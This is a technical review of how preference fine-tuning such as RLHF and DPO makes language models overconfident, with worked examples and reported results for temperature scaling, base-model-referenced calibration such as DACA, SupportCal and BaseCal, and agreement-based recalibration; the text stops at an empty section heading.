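Some image classifiers are badly overconfident, even though developers train them with a loss similar to the one used for language models. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this difference in calibration to when training stops. Developers of language models usually stop before the loss on held-out text begins to rise. Developers of classifiers often continue because they care about the error rate, which can keep falling while the loss rises.

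SFT minimises the same loss as pretraining, so the argument can apply to it too. RLHF and DPO minimise different losses, so there is no longer a reason to expect calibration, though Nakkiran and colleagues point out that their theory doesn't rule it out. The theory also doesn't predict that the errors will be towards overconfidence. Their direction depends on what training with a reward does to the probabilities.

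### What a reward does to the probabilities

Maximising a reward favours giving the same answer every time. Suppose a model gives two answers to a question with calibrated probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Sampling from these probabilities earns an average reward of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while always giving the likelier answer earns 0.6. Training would therefore push the probability it gives the likelier answer toward 100%, although that answer would still be right only 60% of the time.

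Rewards based on preferences have the same effect. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a case where raters prefer one response to another 51% of the time. An accurate reward model gives the preferred response a slightly higher reward, and a language model that maximises reward alone then produces that response every time.

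In practice, RLHF includes a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, the reference model, which is usually the SFT version. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a given prompt, training looks for the probabilities π that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

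where r(y) is the reward for response y and π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model. To find the maximum, define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and dividing by the total Z:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Substituting this into the objective gives β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the optimum. DPO is built on the same formula.

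For example, take reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a reward that is higher by 1 for the first answer, and β = 0.5. The first answer's odds are multiplied by e² ≈ 7.39, and its probability rises to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 7.39}{0.6 \times 7.39 + 0.4} \approx 0.917$$

With a stronger penalty (β = 1), it would rise only to 0.80. With β = 0.1, it would exceed 0.9999.

Whether this makes the model overconfident depends on how well the reward tracks correctness. Suppose there are many such questions, and the first answer is right on 60% of them:

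- If the reward favours the first answer on every question, the model has 92% confidence and is right 60% of the time.
- If the reward always favours the right answer, the second answer's probability rises to 0.83 on the questions where it is right. The model is then right every time with an average confidence of about 88%, so it is underconfident.
- If the reward favours the right answer on 75% of the questions, whichever answer that is, average confidence is again about 88% and accuracy is 75%.

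Confidence rises in every case. The model becomes overconfident only when its confidence rises more than its accuracy, and in this example a reward model would need to favour the right answer about 88% of the time to prevent overconfidence. Real training stops short of the optimum, and its effects have to carry over from the training prompts to new questions, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

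### When a single temperature can undo the change

The form of the reward determines how easily one can reverse its effect. Suppose the reward for each answer is a constant c times the logarithm of its reference probability. Substituting this into the formula gives

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,c\ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + c/\beta}$$

Preference fine-tuning raises every reference probability to the same power, 1 + c/β, before rescaling. Temperature scaling raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so setting T = 1 + c/β restores the reference probabilities on every question. This is exact for one-token answers, such as the letters in a multiple-choice test. It is approximate for longer answers, because temperature scaling adjusts each token separately rather than the whole response.

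A reward would have roughly this form if raters tended to prefer answers to which the model already gave high probability, perhaps because correct answers tend to get both higher ratings and higher probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that adjusting a single temperature largely restored an RLHF model's calibration. This is consistent with such a reward, but it doesn't establish what that model's reward was like.

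A fixed bonus for style or assurance, by contrast, multiplies an answer's odds by the same factor however likely the answer was before. The table compares the two kinds of reward on two questions, with β = 0.5. In the second and third columns, the reward is 0.5 times the log reference probability. In the last two, it is a bonus of 1 for the first answer.

| Reference probability of first answer | After log-probability reward | Corrected with T = 2 | After bonus for assurance | Corrected with T = 5.93 |
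|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.67 |

After the bonus for assurance is applied, a temperature that corrects the model's confidence on the first question makes it far too unsure on the second. The problem is worse if the assured answer was originally the less likely one. The bonus would raise an assured answer with a reference probability of 0.4 to 0.83, making it the more likely answer. No temperature can reverse this, because temperature scaling never changes the order of the answers.

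### Preference collapse

Even with a perfect reward model, RLHF can make responses more one-sided than raters' preferences. Reward models usually assume that the difference in reward between two responses determines the share of raters who prefer each, so that with a difference of 1, 73% prefer the response with the higher reward. With β = 1, the odds between two responses after RLHF are then the raters' odds multiplied by the reference model's odds.

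Suppose 70% of raters prefer response A to response B, and the reference model favours A by 80% to 20%. Training multiplies the two odds, giving (70/30) × (80/20) ≈ 9.3, so the trained model favours A by about 90% to 10%. It would match the raters' 70% only if the reference model had given both responses equal probability. If the reference model favours A by 99% to 1%, the trained model favours A by almost 98% to 2% even when 70% of raters prefer B.

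Xiao and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case, in which the model almost entirely ignores the minority's preference, "preference collapse". When they sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model's relative probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suggest that differences in length may explain these extreme probabilities, since a long response is usually far less probable than a short one.

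*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, from an overlapping team, uses the term "preference collapse" more broadly, to mean that a model favours the preferred response by a larger ratio than raters do. Xiao and colleagues argue that this tendency spreads to new pairs of responses and then to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that answer is correct.

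This is plausible, but the original mechanism doesn't easily apply to multiple-choice answers. The letters A to D are all one token long, so differences in length can't make one vastly more probable than another, and base models' probabilities for the letters are often well calibrated. The collapse would therefore have to spread to the letters as a learned tendency to favour one option. Xiao and colleagues infer this from the trained models' overconfidence, but they don't vary the amount of collapse and measure how the letters' probabilities change. Also, a model that matched raters' preferences exactly could still be miscalibrated, since the share of people who prefer an answer isn't the probability that it is right.

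### How DPO can exceed raters' preferences

DPO can produce an excessive preference ratio for a more direct reason. Let Δ be the amount by which training has raised the log probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. The loss for the pair is −ln σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. As Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, point out, its slope is

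$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

This derivative is negative at every finite Δ, so widening the gap always lowers the loss, though by less and less as the gap grows.

The gap has a natural limit only if the data contains opposing judgements of the same pair. If seven of ten judgements favour one response and three favour the other, the loss is lowest at βΔ = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. When a pair has only one judgement, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, just as it would if every rater agreed, so more passes through the data keep widening the gap.

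Huang and colleagues tested this by capping βΔ. A pair that reaches the cap stops contributing to training, and the cap is lower for prompts where the reference model is less certain. They trained an instruct version of Mistral-7B on the same preference data for ten passes, with and without the cap, and tested both versions on 22,267 factual questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The table also includes mean confidence, again estimated as accuracy plus ECE.

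| Passes and method | Accuracy | ECE | Approximate mean confidence | Wrong answers with at least 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ordinary DPO | 47.6% | 0.282 | 76% | 1,630 |
| 1, capped | 47.6% | 0.279 | 76% | 1,591 |
| 5, ordinary DPO | 45.8% | 0.354 | 81% | 2,045 |
| 5, capped | 47.5% | 0.298 | 77% | 1,610 |
| 10, ordinary DPO | 42.9% | 0.410 | 84% | 2,137 |
| 10, capped | 47.6% | 0.363 | 84% | 1,480 |

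More DPO raised confidence and lowered accuracy. The cap clearly reduced the number of near-certain errors, which is good evidence that widening gaps cause some of them. But it only delayed the rise in average confidence. After ten passes, mean confidence was about 84% with or without the cap, and ECE differed only because accuracy did. Something other than the widening gaps must also have been raising confidence.

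After a single pass, the cap removed only 2.4% of the near-certain errors, so this mechanism may matter little when developers train briefly. The mechanism also varies by model. Qwen3-8B showed no runaway growth in the gap between its top two tokens, and the cap made almost no difference.

### Do raters and reward models favour confidence?

The explanations so far would apply even if raters had no opinion about confidence. A reward model might also favour responses that sound confident. Leng and colleagues tested this with RewardBench, a set of prompts that each have a better and a worse response. They added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10, and made two copies of each response that were identical except that one ended with a random score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3.

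Leng and colleagues tested ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a DPO model whose probabilities can serve as an implicit reward. Both consistently gave higher rewards to the copies with high confidence scores. This may be reasonable for a good response, but the models did the same for the worse responses, where a high score should count against them. When the better responses had low scores and the worse ones had high scores, the models chose the worse response much more often than they had without scores.

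This bias can't directly explain the rise in stated confidence that Leng and colleagues measured after ordinary PPO. The training prompts did not ask for confidence scores, so the reward model would rarely have had any to reward. The rise must have come indirectly, perhaps from a general preference for assured wording.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score answers to questions about capital cities, varying the wording across 30 common templates. Plain statements such as "It's Nouakchott" scored highest, at 4.03 on average. Emphatic ones such as "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" scored lowest, at −1.86.

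The preference data behind that reward model show a similar but much weaker pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected responses and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected responses, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged responses 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. Raters seem to dislike uncertainty more than they like certainty. Some of the difference may have other causes, since people who hedge may know less and their responses may be worse in other ways. The test of the reward model is stronger on this point because it changed the phrasing while holding the questions constant.

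Zhou and colleagues also compared three versions of GPT-3. The base and SFT versions used more hedges than emphatic phrases when prompted to express certainty, and the RLHF version did the opposite. Removing hedges affects users even if no emphatic phrases replace them. In one experiment, 25 participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

A penalty on hedging can raise sampled confidence if the model hedges more often with its less likely answers. Suppose a model gives answer A in 60 of 100 samples and answer B in 40, and hedges in 12 of the A responses and 20 of the B responses. If training removes all the hedged responses, 48 for A and 20 for B remain, and A's share rises from 60% to 71%. If the model instead hedges a quarter of the time with each answer, 45 and 30 remain, and A's share stays at 60%, because the penalty only moves probability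 between two wordings of the same answer.

### Which explanations have causal evidence?

The best evidence that the training objective matters comes from an experiment that kept the data the same. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, GRPO or DPO on seven sets of questions. They measured confidence on classification questions as the probability of the chosen label. For open questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

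SFT reduced average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, while GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. The training distinguished right answers from wrong ones without using human preferences, so training toward a reward can cause overconfidence even without rater bias. These results fit the local-loss argument, since only SFT minimised the logarithmic loss on right answers.

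The experiment covers only one model, which had already been through reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much calibration a typical model loses in preference fine-tuning. SFT was repairing earlier damage to the model's calibration, while GRPO and DPO were adding to it. Xie and colleagues argue that the damage occurs because reinforcement learning keeps adding probability to any response with even a slight advantage until the model is almost certain of it. This is true when training only maximises reward, but a KL penalty limits how far the probability can rise, as in the example where the first answer stopped at 0.917.

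An experiment by Leng and colleagues comes closest to a causal test of whether bias in the reward model raises confidence. They ran PPO with prompts that sometimes asked for a confidence score, once with the ordinary reward model and once with a version retrained to prefer high confidence scores only on better responses. The second run produced better-calibrated stated confidence, so the reward model can control the confidence a model states. But this doesn't show that bias caused the original overconfidence, because rewarding low confidence scores on poor answers could reduce overconfidence from any source. The SFT models were also overconfident before PPO.

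Some of the rise in answer probabilities may also begin before preference fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues tracked a Llama-3.1-8B model through training and report that SFT had already concentrated probability on fewer tokens, and that preference training then widened the gap between the first and second choices. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work in which Zhu and others identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as main causes of miscalibration. This is compatible with the local-loss argument, which applies only to questions like those in the training data, and only if training stops before the model overfits.

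The evidence is therefore strongest for the objective's effect on answer probabilities, and weaker for the effect of biased rewards on stated confidence. Preference collapse may also spread to multiple-choice letters, but this is still a hypothesis. A more decisive experiment would start from one SFT model and one set of human preference pairs, vary only how often the preferred responses sound confident, and measure answer probabilities, sampled confidence and stated confidence after each run.

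## Can probabilities be corrected after training?

Post-hoc recalibration adjusts a model's confidence after training without changing its answers. It takes far less compute than retraining, and some versions work on models whose weights are private. It can undo the effect of preference fine-tuning only if the distortion follows a regular pattern, and a correction fitted on one subject will work on another only if both share that pattern.

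### Temperature scaling

The simplest method, temperature scaling, fits a single number. A model produces a logit z for each option, and temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T before converting them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

To choose T, a developer collects questions that were not used in training and have known answers, and records the model's logits for each one. For any T, the formula converts these logits into a probability for the right answer to each question. The developer picks the T that minimizes the average negative logarithm of these probabilities and uses it on new questions.

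Suppose a model gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a ratio of 9 to 1. Dividing the logits by 2.5 raises this ratio to the power 1/2.5 = 0.4. Since 9^0.4 ≈ 2.41, the first option's probability becomes 2.41 / 3.41 ≈ 0.71. A probability of 0.99 becomes 0.86, and one of 0.6 becomes 0.54. If a model gave each of its answers a probability of 0.9 and 71% of them were correct, the fit would give T = 2.5.

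Dividing by a positive number keeps the options in the same order, so the model's first choice and its accuracy don't change. This makes temperature scaling a natural baseline for repairs that need more compute, and Xiao and colleagues compare their own fine-tuning method with it. Developers use the fitted T only to read the model's confidence, because generating text at T = 2.5 would make unlikely words much more common and change the answers.

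Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its answer probabilities looked very poorly calibrated, but setting the temperature to T = 2.5 largely fixed them on three evaluations. The same temperature worked for all three, so RLHF seems to have made the probabilities too extreme in much the same way on each.

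Kadavath and colleagues described this as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix. The fixed bonus for assurance described in the previous section is one such distortion.

### Why one temperature can fail

A temperature that suits one set of questions may not suit another. Suppose a model has 90% confidence in every answer to two sets of two-way questions, and is right on 71% of the first set and 90% of the second. The first set needs T = 2.5 and the second needs no correction. Fitting one temperature to both sets gives T ≈ 1.56 and 80% confidence in every answer. That is about 10 points too high on the first set and 10 too low on the second.

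The mathematics of the fit shows why this happens. Let β = 1/T. The slope of the average loss with respect to β is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\sum_k p_{n,k}\,z_{n,k} - z_{n,\text{right}}\right)$$

where z_{n,right} is the logit of the right answer to question n. At the best T this is zero, so the right answers have, on average, the logits that the scaled probabilities predict. That is only one condition, and it applies to the whole set of questions, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

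*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on the four models that Xiao and colleagues had chosen because they were poorly calibrated. The test mixed multiple-choice questions from MMLU, medicine and science. The researchers fitted one temperature on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and replies, and another on questions from the same mixture as the test. The table gives confidence ECE.

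| Model | Uncorrected | T from general instructions | T from similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

A single number fitted on questions similar to the test's brought every model's ECE below 0.06. These models were all trained with DPO or RLHF, so Kadavath and colleagues' result is not limited to one early model. The correction made two of the four models worse calibrated when it was fitted on general instructions instead. Those instructions differ from the test questions in format as well as subject, since a reply to an instruction is a long text and the test uses the probability of a single letter. The experiment doesn't show how much each difference matters.

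### A temperature for each token

The format of a reply matters when fitting a temperature because the tokens that contain the answer make up only a small part of a long reply (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*). A temperature fitted to all the tokens mostly reflects the rest of the text, and can leave the model overconfident about facts.

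Adaptive temperature scaling predicts a separate temperature for every token. It adds a small network, a single transformer layer, that takes as input the language model's final hidden states (the internal numbers from which the model computes its logits). The network outputs a number τ for each position, and the method multiplies the logits there by e^τ, which is equivalent to using a temperature of e^−τ. All the candidates for a given token share one temperature, so their ranking doesn't change.

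When the model's most likely token matches the reference reply, the loss rewards higher probability for that token. Otherwise, it pulls the whole distribution toward giving every token equal probability. A weight α sets the strength of this pull relative to the reward. Xie, Chen and colleagues avoided the ordinary logarithmic loss because, with adaptive temperatures, it can raise the model's confidence even where the model is wrong.

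This loss is not a proper scoring rule for every α. Suppose the model's top token is right with probability a, and the remaining probability is spread evenly over a large vocabulary. The confidence that minimises the loss is then approximately

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,a}{(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,(1-a)}$$

This equals a only when α = 0.5. If a is 70%, the formula gives 95% for α = 0.1 and 61% for α = 0.6. The experiments fit this pattern. For Llama-2-7B-Chat on MMLU, ECE was 0.197 with α = 0.1 and 0.125 with α = 0.5. ECE fell slightly further with α = 0.6, but results on TriviaQA began to get worse.

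Xie, Chen and colleagues fitted a single temperature and adaptive temperatures on instructions unrelated to the tests. Each cell below lists the ECE with no correction, then with a single temperature, then with adaptive temperatures.

| Model | MMLU | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.298 → 0.270 → 0.125 | 0.221 → 0.187 → 0.069 | 0.507 → 0.492 → 0.197 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.228 → 0.175 → 0.092 | 0.150 → 0.065 → 0.061 | 0.484 → 0.443 → 0.192 |
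| Qwen-7B-Chat | 0.141 → 0.093 → 0.050 | 0.272 → 0.269 → 0.254 | 0.372 → 0.313 → 0.165 |

Adaptive temperatures gave a lower ECE than a single temperature in all nine combinations, often by a wide margin. But more flexibility doesn't help by itself. Vector scaling, which fits a separate factor for every token in the vocabulary, raised the ECE of all three models on MMLU. It did very slightly better than adaptive temperatures for Qwen-7B-Chat on TriviaQA.

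For Llama-2-13B-Chat on TriviaQA, the adaptive version cut ECE from 0.150 to 0.061 but left the Brier score at 0.200, while a single temperature lowered it to 0.185. Accuracy was the same throughout, so in this case the adaptive temperatures probably made confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Recalibrating what a model states

Temperature scaling needs the model's logits, which many companies don't provide. Users without logits can still ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage and recalibrate that. To do so, they collect the model's stated confidences on questions with known answers and fit a curve that maps them to the observed accuracy.

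Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters. It converts the stated confidence c to log odds, multiplies by a slope a, adds an offset b and converts back:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(a\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c} + b\right)$$

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time when it states 95% and half of the time when it states 80%. Applying a slope of 0.54 and an offset of −0.75 to the log-odds corrects both figures and turns a stated 90% into 61%. Temperature scaling uses a slope of 1/T and no offset, so it can bring a stated 80% close to 50% but never below it. The offset matters for models that state high confidence on questions they mostly get wrong.

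Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy does not fall as stated confidence rises. Suppose a model states 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% equally often, and the accuracies are 50%, 62%, 58% and 75%. Accuracy drops between 80% and 90%, so the method merges those two groups and uses their average accuracy for both. The corrected probabilities are 50%, 60%, 60% and 75%. Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, but it needs more data than Platt scaling. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) notes that it has no built-in minimum group size, so it can fit noise when there are few examples.

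The same approach works for confidence expressed in words. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) represents a phrase as a distribution over the probabilities that readers might think it conveys, and applies Platt scaling to the mean of that distribution. This consistently worked better than temperature scaling, isotonic regression or histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin.

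These corrections can only use differences in the confidence a model states. If a model writes "95%" after every answer, the best any of them can do is replace 95% with the model's overall accuracy, which leaves discrimination at chance level. A correction can get around this limit by using other information as well. *Pinocchio* (2026), which estimates confidence for models whose internals are hidden, tests a version of Platt scaling that also uses response length.

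### Using the base model in place of labels

Labels are expensive in fields such as medicine, where experts have to mark the answers. Base models are often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so several groups have used these models as a reference instead of labels.

One way to choose T without labelled data is to run the base and fine-tuned models on the same questions and pick the value that brings the fine-tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's, as measured by KL divergence. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, found that this often makes the fine-tuned model underconfident because the two models choose different answers to some questions.

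Suppose the base model gives A 60% and B 40%, while the fine-tuned model gives A 10% and B 90%. No temperature T can make A more likely than B in the fine-tuned model. The closest A can get to the base model's 60% is 50%, at infinite T. Questions like this one raise the fitted T even if the fine-tuned model's 90% was justified.

The base model's confidence is also a poor target when the two models disagree, because it refers to a different answer. Suppose they disagree on 20% of questions. On those questions, the base model is right 30% of the time and the fine-tuned model 60%. If the fine-tuned model adopted the base model's confidence, it would be 30 points underconfident there, which would add 6 points to its average error.

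Luo, Wang and colleagues state that the best temperature T for a question is infinite whenever the base model gives the fine-tuned model's choice less than an equal share of the probability. This is true for two options but not always for four. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives B 73%, A 27% and C and D about 0.003% each, while the base model gives B 20%, A 78% and C and D 1% each. Raising T brings the probabilities of A and B closer together, but raising it too far gives C and D too much probability, so the best T is about 3.4, which is above 1 but finite.

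Their method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), fits T only on questions where the two models choose the same answer, then applies it to every question.

The best-known result is for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 without its base model. Luo, Wang and colleagues used Gemma-3-12B, a base model from Google, as the reference instead. On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 21.2% to 7.0%. With smaller references from Meta and Alibaba, it fell to 8.0% and 7.8%. A reference from another company can work because DACA uses it only to estimate how often the answers the two models share are right. DACA also needs GPT-4o's probabilities for the answer letters, so it can't help when a company hides a model's probabilities.

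DACA also matched temperature scaling with labels. Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, it reduced the average ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.7% to 8.6%, while temperature scaling with labels reduced it to 9.7%. But the labelled method had only a small validation set for each subject, so this doesn't show that calibrating with a base model generally works better than calibrating with labels.

Luo, Wang and colleagues used MedMCQA to test versions of Llama-3.1-8B from three stages of training. Before correction, ECE was 14.9% for the SFT version, 25.1% for the DPO version and 25.2% for the RLVR version. Most of the increase after SFT therefore came with DPO, which adds to the evidence on what causes the damage. DACA brought ECE down to 6.0% or less for all three versions.

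### Restoring some of the disagreements

Leaving out every disagreement discards a lot of data. In *SupportCal*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that the typical fine-tuned model disagreed with its base model on 29% of MedMCQA questions and 47% of MathQA questions. As they put disagreements back into the fit, ECE fell until roughly half were included, then rose. Since disagreements push T upward, this suggests that DACA's temperature tends to be slightly too low.

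SupportCal gives each disagreement a weight between 0 and 1. It divides the probability that the base model gives to the fine-tuned model's answer by the probability it gives to its own first choice. If the base model gives its own choice 45% and the fine-tuned model's choice 40%, this ratio is 0.89. If it gives them 90% and 5%, the ratio is 0.06. The method then calculates the same ratio for one or more other base models of similar size, and the weight is the average of those ratios multiplied by the first one. A disagreement therefore counts for much more when the base models give the two answers similar probabilities than when they give the fine-tuned model's answer a much lower one.

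Across 12 models on MedMCQA, average ECE was 31.9% with no correction, 6.7% with DACA and 5.1% with SupportCal. Across seven models on MathQA, the figures were 26.4%, 7.8% and 5.7%. SupportCal consistently improved on DACA, but the improvement was small compared with DACA's improvement over no correction. On MathQA, more than half of SupportCal's average improvement over DACA came from one model, Yi-1.5-9B.

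Calibration was much worse with both methods when models classified the sentiment of tweets, where average ECE was 16.6% with DACA and 15.1% with SupportCal. Both depend on their reference, and a base model calibrated on exam questions may not be calibrated on tweets. SupportCal also requires a fixed set of options, so it doesn't apply to free-text answers.

### Reading confidence from the base model directly

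*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to free text. Its first method, BaseCal-ReEval, gives the fine-tuned model's response to the base model and uses the average probability that the base model assigns to the response's tokens as the confidence score. This requires running a second model on every answer.

The second method, BaseCal-Proj, avoids running the full base model after training. It trains a linear map from the fine-tuned model's final hidden states to those of the base model on the same text. A user then needs only this map and the base model's output layer to estimate the probabilities the base model would have given. Training uses questions but no labels.

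The table gives ECE for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first four sets have free-text answers, and the last column shows the results of temperature scaling with labels from the same set.

| Question set | Uncorrected | BaseCal-ReEval | BaseCal-Proj | Labelled temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.046 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.209 | 0.093 |
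| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.091 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The linear map worked almost as well as the base model. Tan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning doesn't destroy the information behind the base model's calibration, and a simple transformation can recover much of it.

Large errors remain on three of the free-text sets, though, even when the base model reads the answers itself. One likely reason is that the measure of confidence is an average over tokens, not the probability that an answer is right. Once a response contains "Barack", the token "Obama" is almost certain whether or not the answer is correct, and this raises the average. When Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were calibrated, they instead measured confidence by how often a model's own samples agreed in meaning.

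Tan and colleagues also tested whether each correction carried over from one free-text set to another. On average, the ECE of BaseCal-Proj hardly changed, while that of a temperature fitted with labels rose by 0.089. The fitted temperature started from a much lower average ECE of 0.063 on these four sets, so the rise brings it to about 0.15, still below the 0.20 of BaseCal-Proj. In this test, labels from a different set of questions seem to have been more useful than no labels.

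### Does the base model help with reasoning models?

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) got much worse results from base models in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*. They tested five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They measured the probability that each model's base version gave to that model's responses, once with the reasoning included and once for the answer without it, and compared both with sampled confidence from 100 responses.

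The error in the table is a variant of ECE that squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. The figures are averages over the five models.

| Question set | Error: base model, with reasoning | Error: base model, answer only | Error: sampled confidence | AUROC: base model, with reasoning | AUROC: sampled confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.401 | 0.807 | 0.037 | 0.385 | 0.795 |
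| PolyMath | 0.362 | 0.675 | 0.064 | 0.353 | 0.903 |
| SciQ | 0.245 | 0.608 | 0.168 | 0.418 | 0.817 |
| TriviaQA | 0.245 | 0.479 | 0.123 | 0.357 | 0.894 |
| WebQuestions | 0.136 | 0.346 | 0.204 | 0.429 | 0.718 |

Sampled confidence had the lower error on all five sets except WebQuestions. The base model's AUROC figures are all below 0.5, which is a more serious weakness because it means the model tended to give higher probability to wrong responses.

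Tan and colleagues may have got better results for several reasons, the most important probably being the kind of text involved. They tested ordinary instruct models on factual questions and say their evaluation left out complex reasoning. The Qwen3 models wrote hundreds of tokens even for trivia, averaging about 530 to 1,740 per response. Zollo and colleagues argue that the base model's probabilities don't indicate whether such text is correct, because the text and the abilities behind it are too unlike anything the base model would produce.

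The results on GSM8K support this explanation. The Qwen3 models got 91% of those questions right, so overconfidence alone could not have produced an error of 0.40, let alone 0.81. The base models' probabilities must have been far too low. When a base model is given only the number after a word problem, it has no evidence that correct reasoning produced it. When the reasoning is included, every unexpected choice of words lowers the average, even if the mathematics is right.

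The two studies also used different baselines. Tan and colleagues mainly compared the base model with the fine-tuned model's overconfident probabilities, whereas Zollo and colleagues compared it with 100 samples per question, a much stronger baseline that requires more computation. On TriviaQA, BaseCal-ReEval had an ECE between 0.03 and 0.11 for Tan and colleagues' three models. That is no worse than the 0.12 for sampled confidence in the Qwen3 models, although the models and error measures differ.

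This experiment is therefore evidence against reading confidence from a base model when the fine-tuned model reasons at length. It is less relevant to DACA, which uses the base model only to fit a temperature on multiple-choice questions. A more decisive test would compare the base model's probabilities with sampled confidence in a single model that can answer both with and without reasoning, testing it in both modes.

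### Recalibration without discrimination

The Binary Agreement paper mainly proposes a different method, which needs neither labels nor a base model. The method draws two responses to each unlabelled question and records whether they agree. One pair gives little information about a question, but the rate of agreement over many questions with similar token probabilities estimates their average sampled confidence. Isotonic regression then fits a curve from token probability to agreement, after which a new question needs only one response.

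Over 36 combinations of reasoning model and question set, this reduced average ECE from 0.197 to 0.069, bringing the probabilities much closer to the models' accuracy. The corrected probabilities were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.655 before correction and 0.647 after.

This limit applies to any correction that never reverses the order of two confidences. A strictly increasing curve keeps the order exactly, so AUROC doesn't change. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted Platt scaling to stated confidence in 22 combinations of model and task. The slope was positive every time, so the correction never changed which answers a user would keep after discarding a given share of the least confident answers. Isotonic regression can slightly reduce discrimination because it can give different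 confidences the same corrected value.

Temperature scaling is a partial exception, because with more than two options it can change which questions have the highest confidence. Suppose a model gives its first choice 60% on one question and spreads the rest evenly over three others. On a second question, it gives 58% to its first choice, 40% to its second and 1% to each of the other two. At T = 2.5, the top probability falls to 38% on the first question and 44% on the second, so their order reverses. In one group of decisions in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, the median confidence was 0.999 before temperature scaling. Afterward, the middle 80% of the group ranged from 0.41 to 0.93. But the temperature isn't fitted to rank right answers above wrong ones, so the new order may be better or worse.

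Luo, Wang and colleagues report that answers above any given confidence threshold are more accurate after DACA. This may not reflect better discrimination, because lowering a model's confidence leaves fewer answers above a fixed threshold, and those are the ones it was most confident in. A user could get much the same effect by raising the threshold on the uncorrected model.

A method can improve discrimination only if it uses new information about each answer. Zollo and colleagues also trained a small predictor on the models' hidden states to estimate agreement, using five responses per training question, and AUROC rose to 0.708. Confidence estimated from 100 sampled responses reached an AUROC of 0.836.

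### When the subject changes

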